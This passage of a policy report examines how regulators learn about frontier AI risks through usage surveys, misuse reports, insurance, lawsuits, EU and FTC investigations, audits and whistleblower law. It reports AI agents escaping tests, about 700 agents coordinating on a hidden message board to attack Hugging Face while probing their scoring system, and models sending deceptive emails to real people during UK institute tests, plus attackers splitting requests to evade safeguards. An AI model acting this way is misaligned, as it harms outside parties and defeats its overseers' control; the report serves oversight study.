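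A regulator could learn a lot from a comparison like METR's, because it might show whether people give a new model more freedom as soon as they get it. But Anthropic paid for the runs and, according to Anthropic's technical account, reviewed every group of results before sharing it. The pilot also left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers.

### What official surveys add

A statistical agency can ask businesses about their use of AI from any supplier, including models they run on their own computers. The US Census Bureau does this through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to slides published by the National Academies, the sample is about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels, and each business answers every 12 weeks for a year.

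The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the question to cover use "in any business function", which would include drafting emails. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms said they used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%.

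The new wording makes the trend hard to follow. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a rise from about 5.7% of firms to 9.6%. Under the new question, adoption was about 18% by the end of 2025. A regulator that joined the two series would conclude that AI use had almost doubled in a few months, although most of the jump probably came from the change in wording.

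Surveys also differ in what they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special supplement to the Census survey, finds that the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites another survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

These figures can all be right. If a town has one company with 900 employees that uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each that don't, only 10% of its firms use AI, but 91% of its workers are at a firm that does. Workers may also use a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about.

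| Evidence | Period | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's March 2026 study | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million conversations from both Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | Claude sold through other companies' cloud services |
| OpenAI's consumer data | July 2024 to September 2026 | A sample of messages on individual plans | Enterprise accounts and Codex |
| OpenAI's enterprise study | Organisations that adopted from January 2024, with data to March 2026 | 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations | Personal accounts, the API and other plans |
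| Census Bureau survey | December 2025 to May 2026 | Whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks or expects to within six months | Which model a firm used, and how closely anyone supervised it |

The supplement found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. This figure is more useful to a labour ministry than to a safety regulator. A hospital that uses AI only to decide which patients to see first would count as a narrower adopter than an advertising agency that uses it in ten departments.

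### What nobody's figures show

Business traffic is the largest gap in usage data. Developers sell some customers "zero data retention" terms, under which the developer does not store the customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. A bank or hospital has good reasons to want this, but if a customer's product later harms someone, the developer may have no conversation to examine, and a regulator would have to rely on the customer's own logs.

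A developer can also misread the traffic it keeps. Claude Code splits a programming job into many API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. The developer might see requests to edit a file and run a test without seeing that both are for power station software. The company that built the product knows its purpose but may not know how the model works.

Cloud companies and software firms hold other usage data. Microsoft's Copilot has long used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft runs the product and publishes its own research on it. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes people using Copilot as an everyday assistant across many occupations. Adding Microsoft's figures to OpenAI's would not give total use of OpenAI's models, because the two companies count and classify activity differently. Neither company's figures include privately run copies of models with published weights.

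Governments have collected comparable information in other industries. Stein and Dunlop point out that the UK's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit-card companies. An equivalent for AI could cover monthly use by industry and product, without including any conversations. Stein and Dunlop suggest that regulators could use such figures to find models that critical industries depend on heavily, and place stricter duties on their developers. Competition authorities can already request some of this information, but they mostly do so when investigating mergers.

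### Developers' reports of misuse

Developers look for criminals and foreign spies among their users, close those users' accounts and sometimes publish what they found. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and they claimed to be doing legitimate security work.

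A regulator could learn from this case that safeguards which judge each request separately may miss an attack spread over many requests, and could ask other developers how they handle this. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and published its account about two months later, though it said it had alerted the authorities and affected organisations in the meantime.

Misuse reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. A developer can report only the campaigns it detects, and it chooses which of those to publish. The reports therefore miss attackers who evade detection and those who run open-weight models on their own hardware. A rise in closed accounts or reported incidents may reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

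The reports also serve the developer's interests. A story about catching spies shows customers that the developer is vigilant and its model is powerful. The story can still be true, but a developer has less reason to publish a case in which it failed to notice spies for a year.

### Insurance

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often they will have to pay claims and how much. If an insurer cannot make that estimate, it may exclude the risk from the policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general-liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims that they injured people or damaged their property.

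A regulator could infer from these exclusions that some insurers are worried about AI claims, but not which developers are careless, because an exclusion for generative AI applies to good and bad models alike. The regulator also couldn't estimate the size of the risk from an exclusion, because an exclusion has no price.

Regulators could learn more from specialist policies. In 2025 Armilla, an insurance start-up, began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI products that perform worse than expected. An insurer has to assess a product before it can sensibly sell such a policy. A regulator that could see the assessments would learn how often products fail them and why. It would learn less from the premiums, which also depend on the customer's size and the policy's limits.

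Insurance signals tend to be late. Businesses commonly renew their policies once a year, so an insurer that learned of a new danger in February might not change a customer's terms until the following January. Insurers also need a record of losses, and the record for AI is short.

### Securities filings and share prices

Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about the main risks to their business in annual and quarterly filings. If a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, it must disclose the incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

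Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used this procedure in May 2025. Criminals had paid some of its overseas support workers to copy customer data, and on 11 May they demanded money from the company. Coinbase filed its disclosure on 14 May and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. The filing was prompt, but the four days began only when Coinbase decided the incident was material. The company said its security monitoring had caught workers accessing data improperly in previous months.

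The rule would reveal less about frontier AI. OpenAI was not registered with the SEC at the time of *Whose Risks Count?*, so the rule did not apply to it. Large listed developers can absorb big losses before an incident becomes financially important. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so a $100 million loss would have been 0.03% of it. Investors can care about more than the immediate cost, but an agent that escaped from a test and did little damage would probably not be material to Alphabet's shareholders.

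Share prices move within minutes of public news. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, lost about 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion. Investors had decided that R1, a cheap and capable model released a week earlier by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, might reduce demand for expensive chips.

A regulator could infer from the fall in Nvidia's share price that investors had changed their minds about the cost of building AI. The fall was not evidence of whether R1 was safe. News of a dangerous model could even raise the share price if investors expected the model to need more computing power.

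### Contracts and lawsuits

A contract can be an early signal because the parties negotiate it before anything goes wrong. A customer might demand the right to audit the developer, quick notice of incidents, or compensation for losses the model causes. If many banks began asking for the same protection, a regulator could infer that they had found a common problem. But most contracts are private, so the regulator would usually need to ask the banks about them.

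In February 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department became public. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute showed that major customers do not always push developers towards stricter safeguards, though it did not show whether Claude was reliable enough for either of the banned uses.

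Lawsuits come much later and can contain far more detail. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI 137 days later. In their complaint, they quoted his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

A regulator could use these unproven allegations to ask OpenAI what a flag does. If it only adds a line to a log, the company can detect a crisis without responding to it. No American incident-reporting law for frontier models would have required OpenAI to supply this information. The suit may also have affected the product. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later, though it could already have been planning them.

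Families sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over harm to their children, including a Florida teenager who died in February 2024. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the cases in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family sooner, but it removes the chance that a trial would make the companies' internal documents public.

### Do markets reveal unsafe practice?

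Insurers and buyers of AI have a reason to judge its risks accurately. An insurer that charges a careless company too little will lose money on that company's claims, and a hospital that buys an unreliable model may have to defend itself in court. Both can afford to hire experts, and both can act before a legislature defines what counts as an incident.

Cyber insurance shows that this can work. After a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the insurance broker Marsh reported that American cyber-insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers also began demanding better security, such as a second login step, before selling a policy. Ransomware had the features an insurer needs: attacks were frequent, victims knew they had been attacked, and policyholders submitted the bills.

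Severe accidents with frontier AI would have few of those features. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has a 95% chance of going five years without one (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951), and the second has a 99.5% chance. If neither had a catastrophe in that time, an insurer would have almost no evidence of which was ten times more dangerous. It could base premiums on inspections of their safety practices instead, but the accuracy of the premiums would then depend on the quality of the inspections.

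Much of the harm would also fall on people who are not party to any contract. If the first developer's catastrophe would cost $1 billion, its expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that sold the developer a policy with a $50 million limit would expect to pay only $500,000 a year, so even an accurate premium would reflect only a twentieth of the expected cost. The developer might have to pay the rest of the damages itself, but only up to what it owned, and only if the victims could prove that its model was responsible.

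Customers have trouble judging how safe a model is. A law firm can check whether a model writes good contracts, but it cannot easily find out whether the model tries to escape during the developer's tests. The firm may also have little reason to care, since an escape would probably harm someone else.

Market signals are more useful for finding frequent failures that cost customers money than for finding weaknesses in containment. A regulator could reasonably watch for a rise in insurance claims over faulty AI advice, but it should not treat cheap insurance as evidence that a developer's test environments are secure.

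Sales growth is even weaker evidence. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that weekly enterprise users of Codex had grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales since February. During those months, other OpenAI agents were using the German wiki and got into the Medicare portal. The growth showed that lawyers and salespeople found Codex useful, but not whether OpenAI's agents stayed where they were supposed to be.

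The published usage figures also cannot show whether the incidents deterred customers. The Census results for December 2025 to May 2026 end before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's consumer data run to September. But according to OpenAI's description in the first release, the downloadable files contain only shares and rankings, not total users or messages. If half of ChatGPT's users had left in August and the rest had kept asking about the same things, the shares by topic would not have changed.

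## What can regulators find out by testing, auditing and investigating?

Safety frameworks, incident reports and usage studies are all based on the developer's account. A regulator can check that account by demanding internal documents, testing the model, or relying on an outside examiner to whom the company gives access. By December 2026, public bodies in the EU, the UK and the US were each using at least one of these methods, though their powers differed greatly.

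### The EU's requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information to show whether it is complying. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026.

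The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the Swiss report *KI-Angriffe*.

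It is slightly unclear how binding these first requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises AI systems rather than models, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq, however, describes requests for information in general as legally binding. The Act allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, which supports that reading for models.

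In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, how they had changed their safety practices in response, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If several developers said their new models were harder to monitor, the AI Office would have reason to question any safety framework that relies on monitoring.

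In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to prove that the break-in at Hugging Face was a reportable serious incident, but would still have to overcome the Act's exemption for research.

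Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still working mainly from the companies' written answers. Even honest answers can be wrong, because the companies, as Virkkunen acknowledged, sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office could learn from a request that a company had tested its model for hacking ability, but not whether the test was any good.

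The AI Office has started to gather information through a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies may learn of a harm long before the model's developer does. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate an AI developer without a law on frontier AI, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It had started investigating before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

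On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands.

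Investigators can use testimony and internal documents to learn things that testing a model can't reveal, such as what a company knew. Suppose a company advertises its agents as securely contained while its engineers write to one another about repeated escapes. An investigator who has both the advertisements and the engineers' messages can show that the company misled its customers. But if everyone at the company sincerely believed the agents were contained, there may be no deception to prove.

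Consumer law also limits what the FTC is likely to look for. A misleading privacy policy fits its mandate well, but when a model could help someone make a weapon, no customer has obviously been deceived. The FTC normally keeps documents confidential while it investigates, so Cal OES or the AI Office might learn little from the inquiry until the FTC sues or settles.

Politics may affect how much information companies volunteer. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. A company that suspects a political motive has a reason to hand over only what the subpoena demands.

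### How public institutes get access

As of May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe to have tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had limited access to selected partners, and the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without reaching agreement on access. But OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed.

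The UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its advantage was that developers already worked with it and benefited, because its testers find weaknesses that the companies can fix. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, but it also needs people who can run the tests and a secure place to run them. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to OpenAI's model, its spokesman gave no specifics.

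Testers need more access than an ordinary customer account provides. A tester using a public chatbot cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. The tester needs a version with the filters turned off to measure the ability, and the finished product to measure the filters. To learn how a model behaves as an agent, testers also need to give it tools, time and computing power comparable to what its developer's staff would use.

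In August, the US government agreed its own voluntary framework with the leading developers. A company can submit a model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies before releasing it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models with published weights appear to fall outside it.

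The government asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible. That timing suits a review of what the public will get, but it is late for a model that the developer's staff already use. A company that gave a model to its researchers in February and released it in August could submit it in July, after five months of internal use. One reported condition would partly address this by limiting employees' access to the model during the review, but it could also make developers less willing to volunteer their best research tool for a month.

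The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. But outsiders cannot judge whether the review is strict without knowing which models it covers or what counts as a bad result. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take over the work so that people can question it.

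### The UK institute's July tests

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute carried out 122 cybersecurity evaluation runs. It gave the models internet access and switched off important filters against dangerous cyber activity to see what the models would do without them. The models were supposed to target only systems in the test environment.

Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub (a site where programmers share code), tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software projects, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

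The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. A single run in which a model invented a programmer, opened an account for her and wrote to three maintainers could account for several of them, so 19 actions in 122 runs does not mean that the models misbehaved in 16% of runs. For the same reason, the split of 17 to two is weak evidence that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol.

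Because the filters were off, the tests could not show what a paying customer could make either model do. They also did not test containment, because the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its researchers said they did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

Even so, a regulator could learn from one examiner's evaluations, but not from any company's file, that models from two rival developers had gone after real targets. That makes a misconfigured server or a careless team at one developer a less likely explanation for the summer's incidents. The result was public by 6 August, nine days after the last run, whereas developers had taken up to four months to disclose some of their own cases.

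The tests also showed that the institute had given powerful models an open connection without controls that could stop them from bothering strangers. It responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring. State incident-reporting laws apply to developers, so they would not have required a public tester to report what happened. The institute published anyway, but a government that expands its own testing should hold its testers to the same standard it expects of companies.

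### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI let METR, an evaluation nonprofit, investigate how its agents had behaved. On 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, other developers would need to do more than store the answers securely, because agents trying to learn how they are scored may explore any system that might contain that information.

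An investigator needs the agents' messages and records of their reasoning to reach such a conclusion, and only the developer has all of these. METR cannot subpoena documents, so it could examine only what OpenAI agreed to provide. It also cannot compel anyone to explain who approved the test or why OpenAI took 11 days to discover its own role. Answering those questions requires internal emails and testimony under oath, which the FTC can demand.

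Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC has now drawn METR into its inquiry. The agency could benefit from evidence that METR has already collected and understood. But developers give METR access voluntarily, and they may show it less if they expect its notes to be used in a government case against them. A law guaranteeing evaluators access would reduce this problem, because a company could not respond to a subpoena by shutting them out.

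Outside evaluators could learn more if they worked at a developer all the time instead of arriving after an accident. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this.

Such an evaluator might have caught the warning signs in the Hugging Face case. Nolan relays an account by OpenAI's security researchers, who traced the episode to early May. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which gradually became something like a message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up the work. An evaluator with access to that repository would have had about two months to notice. On-site access is not enough, though, since OpenAI's own staff had the same two months and did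 not prevent the attack.

The usefulness of the pledges will depend on their terms. An evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish, or who may not speak to a regulator, could find a serious weakness and be unable to warn anyone who could act on it. The company could also end a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluator starts asking questions it would rather not answer.

### Audits and the White House Accord

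An auditor checks a company's practice against a standard. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) promised to have their safety controls audited. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

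The Accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also aim to meet by the end of January.

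The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. They can use the time to learn how each company works, but they can't measure compliance before the standards exist. The companies also plan to write the standards together. If they all assume that an isolated test environment will stay isolated, they may write that assumption into the standards, and every auditor could then truthfully report full compliance even if it is wrong. Crowell & Moring add that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns.

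Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because auditors have a reason to avoid upsetting a company that hires them and can replace them. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to audit clients.

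California has begun to regulate AI auditors too. Crowell & Moring report that the state passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating them. The idea of a registry comes from AB 1405, a bill whose 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. A registry like this helps a regulator find out who did an audit and whether anyone has complained about the auditor, but it doesn't give auditors access to anything.

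An early version of SB 813, a more ambitious bill, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to open their files to a certifier, but also a reason to choose the most lenient one. It could also have weakened the lawsuits through which regulators sometimes learn what went wrong.

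Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, so a developer cannot cancel the audit if it dislikes the findings. This kind of audit is a good way to check whether a company followed its published framework.

| Channel | Who chooses and pays the examiner | What the examiner may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | The model, through its API or other technical means, including source code | The Commission |
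| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | What the developer agrees to provide; in July, models with cyber filters off | The government, and the public when the institute publishes |
| US pre-release review | The federal government | A nearly finished closed model, for up to 30 days | Federal officials |
| METR's investigation | METR, a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations | What OpenAI agreed to provide | The public |
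| White House Accord audit | The developer | The developer's controls, monitoring and detection | A committee of the developer's board |

The Accord gives the company the most control over who examines it, and the auditor's report does not go to a government under any of its four layers. A regulator could easily require a copy. Making the auditor independent would be harder, and would probably require a public body to choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work.

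### The case for continuous supervision

Bank regulators monitor large banks continuously. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors can also demand almost any document, question staff, attend internal meetings and ask managers why they were comfortable with a decision.

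Peter Wills argued for similar supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), with powers to delay, modify or prohibit the deployment of a model. The argument is strongest for models used in-house, which change too often for a yearly audit or a check at release to be enough. A company can also prepare for an inspection if it knows the date and the questions. A supervisor who had read OpenAI's monitoring summaries every week in May could have asked why agents were writing to a shared repository, even if no incident-reporting law covered that activity.

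Continuous supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for industries that have few firms and whose failures could do great damage, such as large banks and nuclear power. Frontier AI also has few firms. If a regulator assigned 20 people to each of five developers, and each person cost $400,000 a year including computing and overheads, it would spend $40 million a year, or $8 million per developer. If it recovered its costs through fees, as bank regulators often do, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.04% of that revenue.

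Capture is a more serious objection than cost. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook, or hope to work there. The risk is especially high in frontier AI because developers pay very well and hire from the same small pool of experts as the institutes and evaluation groups. Regulators can move supervisors to a different company every few years and make them wait before joining one they have supervised. But a long wait would deter some of the people a regulator most wants to recruit.

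Teams that each know one company well may miss a weakness that all the companies share. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said bank supervisors had examined banks too much in isolation. Supervisors now do more horizontal examinations, in which they study the same practice at several banks. For frontier AI, one team could examine how every developer isolates its dangerous tests.

Secrecy helps supervisors get information, because companies speak more freely when they expect confidentiality. But it also prevents the public from seeing when a supervisor is too lenient or too demanding. A supervisor's office that held detailed accounts of every developer's defences would also attract spies. Supervisors could reduce that danger by examining the most sensitive material at the company and leaving it there.

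Supervisors can also know about a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. An AI supervisor would need access to information, deadlines for corrections, and the willingness to enforce those deadlines.

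### Staff and budgets

The public bodies that deal with frontier AI are small compared with the companies they examine.

| Body | Staff | Budget | What else the money and staff must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | Research on safeguards and wider risks |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | About €46.5 million in initial funding (2024) | The rest of the AI Act, and support for European AI companies |
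| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No comparable figure | $10 million from Congress (2024, under its earlier name) | Standards and guidelines |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,300 (2024) | About $426 million (2024) | Consumer protection and competition across most of the economy |

The figures are not directly comparable, and some predate the enforcement work of 2026. But they help explain why the UK institute had tested Mythos Preview when the Commission had not, even though the institute had no power to compel anyone. The institute had specialised in testing and hired for it, while the AI Office has to spread a similar number of people over a much wider range of work.

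Other governments also have stronger institutions than technical capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August, so it would have missed confidential testing programmes.

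Reading what companies send is easier than checking it. If 30 companies each sent the AI Office 200 pages, ten people who each read 50 pages a day would finish in 12 working days. Checking a single claim in those pages, such as the score on a test of long hacking tasks, could take specialists weeks and require access to the model, a secure environment and a lot of computing power. With so few specialists, a regulator has to choose which claims to check. It would do best to start with claims that several developers' safety frameworks depend on.

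## What do employees, outside researchers and public databases add?

Employees, outside researchers and public databases can reveal problems even if a developer doesn't report them, which can help a regulator decide which of the developer's claims to check.

### Whom California protects

Any employee in California may report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, and the employer may not retaliate. SB 53 made this general protection more useful for AI, because employees can now report violations of its disclosure rules. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of a company that publishes a misleading statement about its safety framework, which an employee in any department could report to the attorney general.

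SB 53 also protects warnings about the many dangerous practices that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

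| Who speaks, and about what | Does California law protect them? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could escape and cause mass deaths | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| A salesperson gives the same warning, and no law has been broken | Probably not |
| A salesperson tells the attorney general that the company hid a critical safety incident | Yes, with reasonable cause |
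| A contractor who tests models reports either problem | Generally not |
| A safety researcher reports that a chatbot is harming users one at a time, without breaking any law | No |
| A safety researcher gives the first warning to a newspaper | Not explicitly |

It is unclear which employees count as "covered." LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer, because that depends on how much computing power the company has used for training. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

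Earlier drafts of the bill also protected contractors, advisers and board members. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in early September 2025 removed these groups and narrowed the definition of an employee. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and developers hire them to attack models and look for weaknesses. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing, saying that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly, and that companies needed to protect their trade secrets.

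Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit leaks to the press than to limit reports to the attorney general, because SB 53 already exempts those reports from public-records requests. A contractor who found a dangerous weakness could report it to the attorney general without revealing it to a competitor.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The newspaper's further claim that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred is therefore too strong. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but they determine which employees are covered. However, it is hard to judge whether a danger is large enough to count as catastrophic. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and also covers contractors.

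SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel for internal reports and to update each reporter monthly on what the company has done. The company must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except for any report that accuses the recipient. But LawAI warns that a company could often guess who wrote a report, because few people can use the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the author.

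An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If an employee was dismissed and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and gave another reason, which she disputes.

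### Europe and Congress

The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people who work with AI providers. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office should tell them what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

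Most employees of the leading American developers work outside the EU. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Karl Koch, the founder of an AI whistleblower initiative, who notes that American regulators accept tips from abroad although they have limited power to protect the people who send them. The AI Office also has limited power to protect people abroad. An engineer in San Francisco can use its whistleblower tool, but SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators.

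The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

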